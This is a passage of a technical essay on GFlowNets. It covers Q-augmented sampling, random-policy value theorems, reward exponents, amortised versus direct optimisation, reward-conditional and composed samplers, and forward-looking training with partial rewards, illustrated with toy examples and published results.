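The paper also describes a more realistic case, in which a million possible molecules score 0.9 and a dozen score 1. The total rewards of the two groups are 900,000 and 12, so a GFlowNet that was trained on the raw scores and sampled exactly in proportion to reward would produce one of the best molecules about once in 75,000 attempts. It would be nearly useless to a chemist who wanted the best molecules.

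Flow, in the paper's phrase, captures "how much stuff there is" in a branch. Lau and colleagues therefore train a second network, Q, to estimate action values from the same samples, and they combine it with the forward policy in three ways:

- **p-greedy** takes the step with the highest Q with probability p and otherwise follows the forward policy.
- **p-quantile** discards the fraction p of steps with the lowest Q and samples from the rest using the forward policy.
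- **p-of-max** discards every step whose Q is less than p times the highest Q available, and then does the same.

With the two doors and p set to 0.5, p-of-max discards the left door because 1 is less than half of 100. Users can make the builder greedier by changing p, without retraining.

The main test was to build molecules from up to nine fragments, which gives about 10^100 possibilities. The reward was based on how strongly each molecule is predicted to bind to a protein. After training, each method generated 1,000 molecules, and this was repeated with five random seeds. Lower similarity between molecules means a more diverse set.

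| Method | Mean reward | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 0.780 | 0.545 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 0.716 | 0.513 |
| p-greedy | 0.950 | 0.551 |
| p-quantile | 0.955 | 0.509 |
| p-of-max | 0.969 | 0.514 |

The p-of-max variant raised the mean reward from 0.780 to 0.969 without making the molecules more alike. However, the QGFN models also trained on greedier samples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using Q during sampling. A cleaner test added a separately trained Q, only at sampling time, to a GFlowNet trained by ordinary trajectory balance. With p-of-max, the mean reward rose from 0.780 to 0.953, and similarity stayed at 0.545. The forward policy didn't change, so the gain came from information in Q that the policy wasn't using.

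A further experiment tested the steps that p-of-max removes. From a random point in each construction, the authors made the builder take the removed step with the highest probability under the forward policy. These steps had an average probability of 3.5%, in states with about 382 options, and led to much lower rewards. This could be because the removed branches contain many mediocre molecules, or because the forward policy assigned too much probability to some bad steps. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

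Q isn't a substitute for the GFlowNet, though. Lau and colleagues found that a Q-network did badly on its own, and they note that reward maximisers tend to collapse onto a few good solutions. Q could help without identifying the best possible continuation. The useful version came closer to estimating the rewards that the current mixed policy would get, while attempts to learn optimal action values one step at a time worked poorly. Adding the second network increased training time from about three and a half hours to more than six for the p-greedy variant.

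### The value of choosing at random

In *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks*, He and colleagues evaluate a policy that chooses each step uniformly at random and never improves.

Let A(s) be the number of steps out of a state and B(s) the number of steps into it. Each route to a state has a multiplier g, which is the product of A(s)/B(t) over every step from s to t along the way. Multiply each object's reward by its g, and let V(s) be the random builder's expected reward from s onward. The theorem states that

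V(s) = F(s) × g(s)

under two conditions. The backward policy must be uniform, and every route to a given state must have the same multiplier. Trees always meet both conditions.

The proof works backward from the finished objects, where the claim holds by construction. At any earlier state s, the random builder's value is the average of V(t) over the A(s) next states. If the claim holds for those states, each next state t contributes F(t) × g(t)/A(s) to the average. Since g(t) = g(s) × A(s)/B(t), that contribution equals g(s) × F(t)/B(t). Under a uniform backward policy, F(t)/B(t) is the flow that t receives from s, so the contributions add up to g(s) × F(s).

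In the toy case, the first step has three options and each single item has one predecessor, so g(a) = 3. The second step has two options and each pair has two predecessors, so g(ab) is also 3. The adjusted rewards are 24, 12 and 6. When building continues at random from a, the expected adjusted reward is (24 + 12)/2 = 18, and dividing by 3 gives the flow of 6. The expected adjusted reward is 15 from b and 9 from c, which gives flows of 5 and 3.

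The second condition fails in the earlier example, where x is reachable from p or q but y only from q. The multiplier of x is 1 through p and 2 through q, so no single rescaling works. He et al. note that the condition holds for building sets, such as the pairs here, but fails on the standard grid benchmark, where edge cells have fewer moves.

They turned the theorem into a training method and tested it on DNA sequences, RNA sequences and small molecules, after adjusting the construction rules in a few borderline cases so that the condition would hold. On four tasks with 14-letter RNA strings, the method reached 98% to 100% accuracy, while the GFlowNet and soft reinforcement learning baselines ranged from 67% to 90%. It also found more distinct high-scoring sequences on all four tasks. On the third, for example, it found 52, while the baselines found at most 31. On the other problems, it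 performed about as well as the baselines or slightly better.

An accuracy of 100% doesn't prove that the sampler produces sequences in the right proportions. Accuracy here is the sampler's mean reward divided by the mean reward of a correct sampler, capped at 100%, so a sampler that produced high-reward sequences too often would also score 100%.

The theorem partly supports both views. Flow is a rescaled value function, but the policy it evaluates chooses at random and ignores the rewards, and the method has no step in which the builder learns to choose better. Averaging the reward over random continuations and then correcting for the number of options measures how much reward there is, as we would expect from the census picture.

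Although such averages involve no goal, they can still be a good guide to action for a system that has one. He et al. cite Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), who found that always taking the step with the highest value under a random policy could compete with PPO in several standard games.

### From a sum to a maximum

The objection that flow only adds things up also applies to soft values, which reinforcement learning researchers still call values. In the two-door example, the left door has a log reward of log 1 = 0 and an entropy of log 100 = 4.6, while the right door has a log reward of 4.6 and no entropy. Both soft values are 4.6 because entropy and log reward are added with equal weight.

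Designers can change that balance by raising every reward to a power β before training, and they routinely do.

| Exponent β | Left flow | Right flow | Chance of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| ½ | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 4 | 100 | 100,000,000 | 99.9999% |

At exponent 0, every object counts equally, so the flow through each door is the number of outcomes behind it. By exponent 2, the builder goes right 99% of the time. The shift is more gradual in the toy case, where the chance of producing the best pair rises from 57% at exponent 1 to 76% at 2 and 99.6% at 8.

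The objection about backward policies also weakens. Taking the β-th root of a flow returns it to the scale of the original rewards, and as β grows this root approaches the best reachable reward. On graphs with many routes, this holds if the backward policy gives every predecessor a positive share. For a, b and c the limits are 8, 8 and 4, whether the shares are even or 99 to 1. The backward policy still affects whether the builder reaches ab through a or through b, but the chance of starting with c falls to zero.

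The exponent needed depends on the problem. If a million molecules score 0.9 and a dozen score 1, the exponent must be about 108 for the dozen to make up half the samples. At 32, they would make up about one sample in 2,900. Lau and colleagues used an exponent of 32 for all the trajectory balance and QGFN models in their molecule experiments, so the baseline, with a mean reward of 0.780, already strongly favored high-scoring molecules, and adding Q still raised the mean a good deal.

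In practice, high exponents make training less numerically stable, and the sampler may stop exploring objects with middling rewards and concentrate on the few good ones it has found. In the molecule experiments, raising the exponent increased the mean reward of ordinary GFlowNets until diversity dropped sharply.

This makes planning toward outcomes seem a matter of degree. The rewards have no effect on the builder's choices at exponent 0, but they do at any exponent above 0, and the preference for the best outcomes grows smoothly as the exponent rises. The training method and the formula for the policy are the same at exponent 1 as at exponent 32. Someone who calls the first only sampling and the second planning can therefore cite a difference in what the builder produces, but not in the kind of computation.

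The exponent measures the degree only if there is an independent reason to start from the original reward. The square of a reward is also a reward, and training on it at exponent 1 gives the same sampler as training on the original at exponent 2. There is such a reason when the sampler draws causal graphs that might explain a dataset. At exponent 1 it draws each graph with its posterior probability, and at exponent 2 it is overconfident in the leading explanations. A binding score gives no comparable reason to choose exponent 1, because the exponent there expresses how much more the designers want the best molecules than the good ones. The description of flow as probability mass therefore fits the sampler of causal graphs much better than a molecule builder trained at exponent 32.

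## The view that lookahead is done in training and stored

A trained network computes flow in one pass from the current state, whether flow is a soft value or an amount of probability mass. A third view is that a GFlowNet acts with foresight because training has already carried information about rewards back to the early choices, but that it does not examine future states when it acts. Whitammer and colleagues write that the computation this requires happens during learning, "not through search at generation time".

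This view is about when the lookahead happens, so it is compatible with either account of what flow is. Training involves literal lookahead because it builds complete objects, scores them and uses the scores to adjust the choices that led to them. If the network's choices then depend only on its stored weights, changing the reward after training should not change what it builds.

### How a reward reaches the first step

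Suppose a GFlowNet writes four-letter strings from left to right and, for simplicity, stores a separate number for each state and step. All its flows and probabilities are correct until the reward of one string x, reached by the route s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → x, rises 16-fold.

Under detailed balance, only the last step now violates its condition, by log 16, or 2.77. The first training pass over this route raises F(s₃) and the probability of finishing x from s₃, and changes nothing else. F(s₃) is then too high relative to F(s₂), so the second pass also raises F(s₂). The change reaches s₁ on the third pass and the probabilities for the first letter on the fourth. With a 60-letter string, the probabilities for the first letter would not change until the 60th pass.

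Trajectory balance compares the two ends of the whole route, so all four steps share one mismatch of log 16. A single pass raises Z and all four probabilities.

Subtrajectory balance falls in between. The route contains ten stretches, and the four that end at x are now out of balance. All four include the last step, but only the complete route includes the first. The table shows how hard the first update pushes on the log probability of each step, relative to the last step, with λ = 0.9, the value Madan and colleagues used in their grid experiments.

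| Training condition | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Trajectory balance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As λ approaches zero, the middle row turns into the first, and as λ grows it turns into the last.

Trajectory balance is fast, but its updates are noisier. Madan and colleagues measured the noise on an 8 × 8 grid by comparing updates computed from 64 routes with updates computed from 1,024. Detailed balance gave the most consistent updates and trajectory balance the least. In the middle of training, the 64-route subtrajectory update was even closer to the 1,024-route trajectory balance update than the 64-route trajectory balance update was.

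Slow transport seems to hurt performance on long constructions. Whitammer and colleagues had samplers write 120-bit strings in chunks of 1 to 10 bits, so a string took 120 to 12 steps. Flow matching, which amounts to detailed balance on a tree, matched the rewards better with fewer steps. Madan and colleagues generated peptides of up to 60 amino acids and proteins of 237, and averaged the rewards of the best 100 samples from each method. On the peptides, subtrajectory balance scored 0.96, trajectory balance 0.90 and flow matching 0.78. On the proteins, the same methods scored 1.18, 0.76 and 0.30.

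The count of one step per pass is exact only when a table stores a separate number for each state. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an update at s₃ also changes the output at s₁. Whitammer and colleagues note that information about later rewards can affect early choices in this way before the step-by-step corrections reach them.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, distinguishes direct optimisation from amortised optimisation, which covers this kind of storage. A direct optimiser works out its answer afresh for each situation, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An amortised optimiser applies a learned function that maps situations to answers. Millidge counts Q-learning and policy gradient methods as amortised because they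 use rewards only to update a network. By that standard, an ordinary GFlowNet is amortised too.

A direct optimiser can search deeper if it has more computing time when choosing, and its behaviour can end up arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortised optimiser makes one pass through its network, and its performance in a new situation depends on how well the learned function generalises. Millidge argues that with unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best solution, while an amortised one would reproduce the distribution of solutions implied by its training data. A perfect GFlowNet also reproduces a distribution, but one defined by a reward function rather than a fixed dataset.

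Millidge concludes that if the distribution gives little probability to unsafe outcomes, better training should make the system safer, and the main remaining danger is bad generalisation.

Readers of the essay objected that any task can be phrased as modelling a distribution, so describing a system this way doesn't show that it is harmless. This seems right for GFlowNets. A reward that scores toxic molecules highly defines a distribution that favours them, and better training brings the sampler closer to that distribution. Another reader pointed out that an amortised system may generate its own training data, and that with enough computation this data will include the solutions a direct optimiser would have found, even the unwanted ones. GFlowNet training is much like this, since it explores to find high-reward objects.

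Another objection was that direct and amortised optimisation are ends of a range, which one reader called the "optimizer-controller spectrum". Millidge's own examples support this. The Go program AlphaGo searches when choosing a move, but it uses a learned network to guide which moves it searches and to estimate the value of positions so that the search can stop early. Millidge also expects capable future systems to be mostly amortised hybrids. Some readers went further and doubted that anyone knows enough to rule out direct optimisation inside a single pass through a network.

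One reader gives the example of a reward model that scores a language model's answers. Developers can train the language model against those scores, or leave it unchanged, generate many answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one. If they replace the reward model, the system that selects among answers uses the new scores on the next question, while the trained model needs more training to reflect them.

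### Changing the reward after training

Psychologists use the same contrast to tell habits from goal-directed actions. In a devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. While the rat is away from the lever, the experimenters make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing.

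If the rat works out what the lever leads to, it should press less. Researchers call this model-based behaviour, because it relies on a model of what leads to what. If the rat relies on a cached value, a stored estimate of how good pressing has been, it should keep pressing as before. Rats tend to press less after moderate training, but often keep pressing after long training. Millidge notes that people also mix the two, relying on amortised responses when a task is familiar or their minds are busy with something else.

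The three-item toy case allows a similar test. A GFlowNet has learned the rewards 8, 4 and 2 for ab, ac and bc, and after training the reward of bc rises from 2 to 50. Under the uniform backward policy, the correct flows become F(a) = 6, F(b) = 29 and F(c) = 27, with Z = 62. A correct sampler would build bc about 81% of the time, but the stored policy still builds it about 14% of the time. It also still starts with a more often than with b or c, although a should now be the least likely first pick.

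This failure is less informative than it looks because it is guaranteed: the forward policy takes only the current state as input, so the new reward cannot affect it. The rat, by contrast, has tasted the food since it went bad. A closer parallel would use training to correct the choice of the second item, which is one step from the changed reward, and then check whether the first choice also changes.

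| Sampler | Probabilities of a, b and c as first pick | Chance of bc |
|---|---|---|
| Stored policy | 6/14, 5/14, 3/14 | 14% |
| Only the second pick retrained | 6/14, 5/14, 3/14 | 51% |
| Correct for the new reward | 6/62, 29/62, 27/62 | 81% |

In the middle row, the builder almost always completes bc once it has picked b or c, but 43% of the time it still starts with a, when the correct rate is 10%. Cached choices produce this pattern when they are stored in a table of separate numbers. A builder that worked forward from the start using the corrected second step would change its first pick immediately.

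With further training, the first pick would adjust to the new reward, because the old policy already builds bc fairly often. The adjustment is harder when the old reward was tiny. If R(bc) had been 0.002 during training, the sampler would build bc only about once in 6,000 attempts, and it would get no information about the change until it did. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) makes the general point that training can't enforce balance in a region it doesn't visit.

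The average loss can be low despite an error like this. Just after the change from 2 to 50, the average squared-log loss under trajectory balance is about 1.5 on routes drawn from the old policy. After a change from 0.002 to 50, it is about 0.017, although the correct share of bc is 81% in both cases. This is why the error bound of Hu and colleagues depends on coverage as well as average loss.

### Samplers that respond without retraining

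A network can respond to a new reward if it takes a description of the reward as an input. Bengio and colleagues call such a network a conditional GFlowNet. It trains on a family of rewards, and the extra input indicates which reward applies.

The simplest family of rewards is one reward raised to different powers. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023) trained one network to produce schedules at many "temperatures", which set the power and so control how strongly the network favours the best schedules. A user can then choose the temperature when sampling, without training a separate network for each. The paper justifies this with a proof that flows vary continuously with the reward, so a small change in temperature requires only a small change in what the network computes.

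Kim, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets*, found that the usual design for a single network covering all values of the exponent β, which feeds β into the network's layers, was numerically harder to train than a separate network for each β. They instead divided the policy's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, by a learned function of β, which made training faster and more stable.

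Scaling the logits isn't enough for exact sampling in general, as the toy case shows. With the uniform backward policy, squaring the original rewards changes the first-pick ratio of a to b from 1.20 to 1.18, and the ratio of b to c from 1.67 to 3.40. Dividing every logit by the same number would raise both ratios or lower both. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that scaling alone has limited expressive power and suggest combining it with the usual design. Even then, sampling is exact only if the network satisfies its balance condition at the chosen β. For β outside the training range, accuracy depends on how well the network generalises, which they tested by experiment.

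If someone changed β from 1 to 2, a well-trained network of this kind would immediately start with c 12% of the time instead of 21%. It would do so without any search, because training had stored policies for both settings. A fast response to a new reward therefore doesn't prove that a system computes the future when it chooses. A test for that needs a reward outside the family that the network trained on. Raising R(bc) to 50 creates one, because bc is the worst pair at every positive β in that family.

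In *Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Generative Flow Networks*, Pan, Jain and colleagues (2023) wanted to handle rewards that were unknown during training. For example, a sampler trained to produce RNA sequences that bind to one target has to be retrained from scratch for another. They trained a network, without any task reward, to reach any finished object y given to it as a goal. Most early attempts miss the goal, so they also trained it on routes from a separate exploring network, using the object at the end of each route as the goal.

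The result is a set of flows F(s | y), one for each possible goal. For a new reward r, the right policy is

P(t | s) = Σ_y r(y) F(s | y) P_F(t | s, y) / Σ_y r(y) F(s | y)

This works because flows can be added. If one flow delivers the right amount to ab and another to bc, their sum delivers the right amount to both. In the toy case with the new rewards, b gets 8 × ½ from ab and 50 × ½ from bc. The sum is 29, which is the correct flow for b, and the network needs no retraining.

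Such a builder passes the changed-reward test by combining stored knowledge with fresh calculation. It learns how to reach each outcome during training, but it looks up the reward of every outcome at every step. That makes it much closer to search than an ordinary GFlowNet, although it doesn't generate the intermediate steps. The formula is exact if the network has learned to reach every outcome perfectly and the sum includes every outcome.

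Computing the sum exactly is infeasible with 10^16 outcomes, and estimating it by sampling at every step is slow. Pan and colleagues therefore train another network to predict the sum for each new task. This makes sampling fast again, but the new reward is once more stored in a network, so the next change of reward requires another round of training. Their method still avoids learning from scratch how to reach outcomes.

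In *Routing by Reaching*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2026) combine GFlowNets trained separately, possibly by other people, for one objective each. They mix the networks' forward policies at every step. For a weighted sum of rewards, the weight of network i at state s is proportional to ωᵢFᵢ(s), where ωᵢ is the importance of its objective and Fᵢ(s) is its flow at s.

A designer could handle the change in bc by keeping the original toy network and adding a second one whose reward is 1 for bc and 0 for the other pairs. Giving the second network an importance of 48 produces the rewards 8, 4 and 50. At the start, the two networks have weights of 14 and 48. If the builder picks b, the weights become 5 and 24. If it picks a, they become 6 and 0, which removes the second network because bc is no longer possible. The mixture builds bc with probability 50/62.

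Here the builder does use flows while it acts, even if training never produced them explicitly. For networks trained with trajectory balance, Yoon and colleagues recover Fᵢ(s) with the path formula given earlier, which uses only the steps taken so far, so computing the weights doesn't require examining later states. They interpret the weights through Fᵢ(s)/Zᵢ, the probability that network i would have reached s, which fits the view of flow as probability mass.

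On a 32 × 32 grid, they measured the total absolute difference between the sampled and correct probabilities. The method's error was 0.003, whether it combined two objectives or five. A single network conditioned on the importance of each objective had a larger error, which rose from 0.021 to 0.048 as the number of objectives grew. Mixing the policies without the flows gave errors of around 0.1, so most of the accuracy came from the flows.

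Yoon and colleagues proved that the method is exact for weighted sums if the networks are exact and share the same state graph, and the weights in the sum are non-negative. Without negative weights, it is awkward to lower a reward. To halve the share of ab relative to the other pairs, a designer would have to add a network that doubles the rewards of ac and bc.

For other combinations the method is only approximate. Flows add when rewards add, but squaring the rewards doesn't square the flows, because the square of a sum isn't the sum of the squares. The grid errors ranged from 0.07 to 0.23 on nine combinations that favoured objects scoring high on two objectives, or on one but not the other. The molecule experiments also fell outside the theorem because they used an exponent of 32, but the mixtures mostly matched or beat networks trained jointly on all the objectives. Sampling a molecule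 for two combined objectives took about 30 milliseconds, compared with 22 for a jointly trained network.

A new objective still needs its own trained network. The toy mixture could respond to the higher reward for bc only because someone had trained a network to build bc.

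## Whether credit for partial objects adds foresight

Information about a reward can take many training passes to travel from the end of a route back to the first step. The distance is shorter for some objects because a designer can score them before they are finished. A half-filled set already contains items that will count toward its total, and a half-built molecule already has a predicted binding strength. Pan and colleagues used such scores in *Better Training of GFlowNets with Local Credit and Incomplete Trajectories* and called the result a forward-looking GFlowNet.

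Once both are fully trained with the same backward policy, a forward-looking GFlowNet looks exactly as far ahead as an ordinary one, despite its name. Scoring partial objects can change how quickly it trains.

### Dividing out what is already earned

The method assumes that every state s has a partial reward r(s), which equals 1 at the start and R(x) at a finished object x. Sometimes the reward is a product of factors that become known one at a time, as in the toy case with items a, b and c. In other problems, designers can apply the scoring function for finished objects to unfinished ones.

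The forward-looking flow is the ordinary flow divided by the partial reward:

F̃(s) = F(s) / r(s) = Σₓ P_B(s | x) × R(x) / r(s)

The ratio R(x)/r(s) is the factor by which the reward grows from s to x. In the toy case with the uniform backward policy, the partial reward of a single item is that item's own factor.

| First item | Partial reward | Flow | Forward-looking flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
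| b | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The order reverses because a builder that holds a has already used the best item and can add only b or c. A builder that holds c can still add a or b, so its forward-looking flow is half of 4 plus half of 2, which is 3.

The builder needs both scores to choose the first item correctly. Partial rewards alone would make it start with a 57% of the time, and forward-looking flows alone would make it start with c 43% of the time. Multiplying the two gives the correct ratio of 6:5:3. The name "forward-looking" fits the learned flow, which covers only what is still to come, but the partial score describes what the builder has already made.

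To train the network, Pan and colleagues modified detailed balance. For every step from s to t, the new condition is

F̃(s) × P_F(t | s) = F̃(t) × P_B(s | t) × r(t) / r(s)

with F̃(x) = 1 at finished objects. For the step from a to ab, the left side is 1.5 × 4/6 = 1 and the right side is 1 × ½ × 8/4 = 1. The loss is again the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

[log F̃(s) + log P_F(t | s) − log F̃(t) − log P_B(s | t) − log r(t) + log r(s)]²

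The proof that this leaves the target distribution alone takes two lines. Multiply both sides of the condition by r(s), and write F̂(s) for r(s) × F̃(s). The result is

F̂(s) × P_F(t | s) = F̂(t) × P_B(s | t)

which is ordinary detailed balance. At finished objects F̂(x) = R(x), so the old guarantee of correct sampling applies.

If the builder may stop at any state s and collect r(s), the forward-looking flow F̃(s) is the reciprocal of the probability of stopping there. The flow into stopping, F(s) × P_F(stop | s), must equal r(s), so F̃(s) = F(s)/r(s) = 1/P_F(stop | s). If F̃(s) = 4, for example, the builder stops at s a quarter of the time, and the other three quarters of the flow goes on to larger objects.

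The same change works for subtrajectory balance, but it has no effect on trajectory balance, because the intermediate partial rewards cancel over a complete route and only R(x) remains.

### The same idea in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers have long given extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The learner may collect these rewards instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds Φ(t) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to t. The potentials of intermediate states cancel along a route, so the total added reward depends only on the route's two ends.

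They proved that this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Apart from rescaling the rewards, it is the only kind of change guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result to characterise every transformation that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

A bonus that is never taken back would make the toy sampler return pairs in the wrong proportions. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of log 2 for starting with a in the soft reinforcement learning version with its per-step penalties. Every route that starts with a then counts double. The pairs ab, ac and bc get weights of 12, 6 and 2, so the sampler returns them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time instead of 57%, 29% and 14%.

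Forward-looking training is potential-based shaping with Φ(s) = log r(s). Added to the per-step tolls of Tiapkin and colleagues, it means that a step from s to t earns

log P_B(s | t) + log r(t) − log r(s)

and finishing earns nothing, because the steps have already paid out the whole reward. On the route through a to ab, the first step earns log 4 and the second earns −log 2 + log 2 = 0. The total is log 4, as it was before shaping.

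The soft value of every state s falls by log r(s), from log F(s) to log F̃(s), so the logarithm of the forward-looking flow is also a soft value, for the shaped rewards. The values of all the steps out of s fall by the same amount, which leaves the differences between them, and therefore the policy, unchanged.

Niu and colleagues note that each backward policy has only one optimal forward policy. A forward-looking GFlowNet and an ordinary one with the same fixed backward policy must therefore have identical probabilities at every state if both train perfectly, so partial credit adds no foresight to that policy. If the two networks learn their backward policies, they may learn different ones, but both will still produce finished objects in the same proportions.

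### Where the speed comes from

Shaping changes where learning starts. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose Q-values start at the potential. Forward-looking GFlowNets have a close parallel. Pan and colleagues point out that one can train with ordinary detailed balance and compute the log flow as log r(s) plus a network's output. The network then has to learn only the correction to the partial score.

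That correction can be much smaller than the flow itself. Suppose a builder picks 20 of 30 elements, each element adds its own score to the log reward, and the scores are evenly spaced from −1 to 1. Just before the last pick, the best 19-element state has about 490,000 times the flow of the worst, while the forward-looking flows of 19-element states differ by a factor of at most 3.7.

Partial scores also let some reward changes affect early choices in fewer passes, but not all. In the earlier example of four-letter strings, a changed reward needed four passes to reach the choice of the first letter under detailed balance. If the first letter's own factor rises, the forward-looking condition for the first step no longer holds, so the first pass already makes that letter more likely. If the change instead concerns how the last letter combines with the others, only the condition for the last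 step fails, and the change still needs four passes to reach the first choice.

So partial credit speeds up learning about the part of the object already built, but learning about later parts still proceeds step by step, as in any GFlowNet trained by detailed balance.

### What the experiments measured

Pan and colleagues began with sets, where partial scores are ideal because each element contributes a fixed amount to the log reward. They tested three versions of the task, choosing 20 elements out of 30, 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 100. For each method, they counted the modes (distinct sets with a reward above a threshold) found during training and averaged the rewards of the 100 best distinct sets.

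Forward-looking training beat detailed balance, trajectory balance and subtrajectory balance on both measures, with a larger lead on larger tasks. Trajectory balance got worse as the routes grew longer, which the authors attribute to noisier updates. Adding partial scores to subtrajectory balance also helped, especially on larger sets.

The second task was the bit-string problem with hidden targets, using strings of 120, 140 and 160 bits written in four-bit words. The reward formula is based on the edit distance to the nearest target, and the partial score applied the same formula to the unfinished string. Forward-looking training found more modes than detailed balance and trajectory balance, and the gap was again wider on longer strings.

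On the molecule problem from the June 2021 paper, the partial score was the predicted binding strength of the incomplete molecule. With this score, the 100 best molecules had higher rewards and were less alike. On held-out molecules, the sampler's log probabilities also had a higher rank correlation with the log rewards. Only this correlation is evidence about whether the sampler produces objects in the right proportions. The other measures show how many good objects a method found.

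The proof requires F̃(x) = 1 at finished objects. A programmer can easily forget to enforce this, because the network also outputs a forward-looking flow for finished objects. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) proved that without this constraint, a sampler with zero loss everywhere produces x in proportion to R(x) × F̃(x).

In the toy case, suppose the network's output for bc drifts to 6 while its outputs for ab and ac stay at 1. The other values can adjust so that every step balances. The weights of ab, ac and bc are then 8, 4 and 12, so the sampler builds bc, the worst pair, half the time despite a perfect training score.

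da Silva and colleagues have strong reasons to believe that some of the experiments by Pan and colleagues left out the constraint. They tested the unconstrained version on sets and on multisets, in which elements can repeat. It found more high-reward objects than trajectory balance did, but it learned the wrong distribution, while trajectory balance learned the right one. When they repeated their experiments with the code that Pan and colleagues had released, the results were similar.

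The accuracy measure that He and colleagues used for their random-policy method compares mean rewards and is capped at 100%, and it did not detect the fault. The unconstrained version scored 100% on both tasks, while trajectory balance scored 94% on sets and 81% on multisets. Part of the reported advantage on sets may therefore come from the sampler targeting a different distribution. The theorem still holds for code that includes the constraint.

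*Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (Chen, Drapeau and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent comparison. It tests a different change to training, but its baselines include ordinary and forward-looking versions of the same methods. The table gives the average number of modes over five runs, out of a maximum of 60 for bit strings.

| Task | Detailed balance | With partial scores | Subtrajectory balance | With partial scores |
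|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sets | 24.8 | 83.0 | 20.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium sets | 0 | 14.2 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Large sets | 0 | 247.6 | 0 | 118.6 |
| 120 bits, 2-bit words | 0.6 | 60.0 | 22.8 | 55.4 |
| 120 bits, 10-bit words | 6.8 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 35.2 |
| Molecules | 10.0 | 9.0 | 22.2 | 16.0 |

Partial scores produce large gains on sets and bit strings. With 2-bit words, a string takes 60 steps to build, and partial scores raised the number of modes found by detailed balance from almost none to all 60. With 10-bit words, a string takes 12 steps, and partial scores added 14 modes. This fits the claim that partial credit helps most on long routes, though longer words also mean many more options at each step.

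On molecules, the partial scores did not help the builder find more modes, and with subtrajectory balance it found fewer. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, reported better results. The effect could be weak because molecules take only a few steps to build, which leaves less delay to remove, and because the predicted binding of half a molecule isn't a factor of the final reward in the way that an element's score is.

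When Chen and colleagues added partial scores to detailed balance, the rank correlation between probability and reward fell from 0.98 to 0.90 on large sets. With subtrajectory balance, it fell from 0.94 to 0.90. On small sets it barely changed. Chen and colleagues left out the correlations for the forward-looking methods on molecules because da Silva and colleagues had identified a bias in those methods' target. Rank correlation is also a lenient test, since a sampler that drew objects in proportion to the square of the reward would still score 1.

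Intermediate signals have also helped a related kind of sampler, which turns random noise into a sample through many small changes. Zhang et al. (2024), in *Diffusion Generative Flow Samplers*, report that their method estimated the normalisation constant, the counterpart of Z, more accurately than closely related methods. This improvement is better evidence of accuracy than a count of modes.

### Learning without finished objects

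Partial scores allow training on routes that never reach the end. Pan and colleagues compare this to human thought, in which working memory holds only a handful of symbols, so people rarely form a complete explanation of what they see but still seem to learn from partial ones.

They tested this on the three set tasks by cutting off every training route at a random point before the set was finished. The forward-looking GFlowNet did almost as well as it did with complete routes, and its advantage over the other methods grew as the routes got longer. Detailed balance and subtrajectory balance had no useful signal, because their only information about the reward comes from finished objects, and trajectory balance can't run on incomplete routes.

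The toy case shows how little of this apparent foresight about unseen outcomes can come from the training condition itself. If every route stops after one item, the network trains only on the partial rewards 4, 2 and 1. Suppose it gives all three items a forward-looking flow of 1 and picks them in the ratio 4:2:1. Every step in training is then balanced. The correct forward-looking flows of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 can also balance these steps, as can any other set of positive numbers.

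Anything the network gets right about the missing steps must therefore come from generalisation. Pan and colleagues likewise say that the scores on incomplete routes must contain enough information to predict later scores. This prediction is easier for sets, because an element is worth the same whenever the builder adds it.

Even a builder with no foresight does fairly well on a problem like that. If the toy builder picks both items in proportion to their own factors, it returns ab, ac and bc 61%, 29% and 10% of the time, compared with the correct 57%, 29% and 14%. Good results with incomplete routes on additive rewards are therefore consistent with very little lookahead, and a stronger test needs objects whose value depends on how their parts combine.

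### When two poor items are valuable together

Raising R(bc) from 2 to 50, as in the earlier test of stored policies, creates such a case. Items b and c keep their low partial rewards of 2 and 1, but together they are now by far the best pair. The correct flows for a, b and c are 6, 29 and 27, which give forward-looking flows of 1.5, 14.5 and 27.

A fully trained forward-looking GFlowNet handles this correctly. It multiplies c's partial reward of 1 by 27, the factor for what is still to come, and starts with c 44% of the time. The foresight comes entirely from the 27, since the partial reward adds none and is misleading here.

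The misleading scores make training harder. If the network's first estimate of every forward-looking flow is 1, a builder that follows those estimates starts with *a* 57% of the time, when the correct figure is 10%. A builder that chose at random would be closer, at 33%. The network also has more to learn with partial scores, because the forward-looking flows of the three items differ by a factor of 18, while their ordinary flows differ by a factor of at most 4.8.

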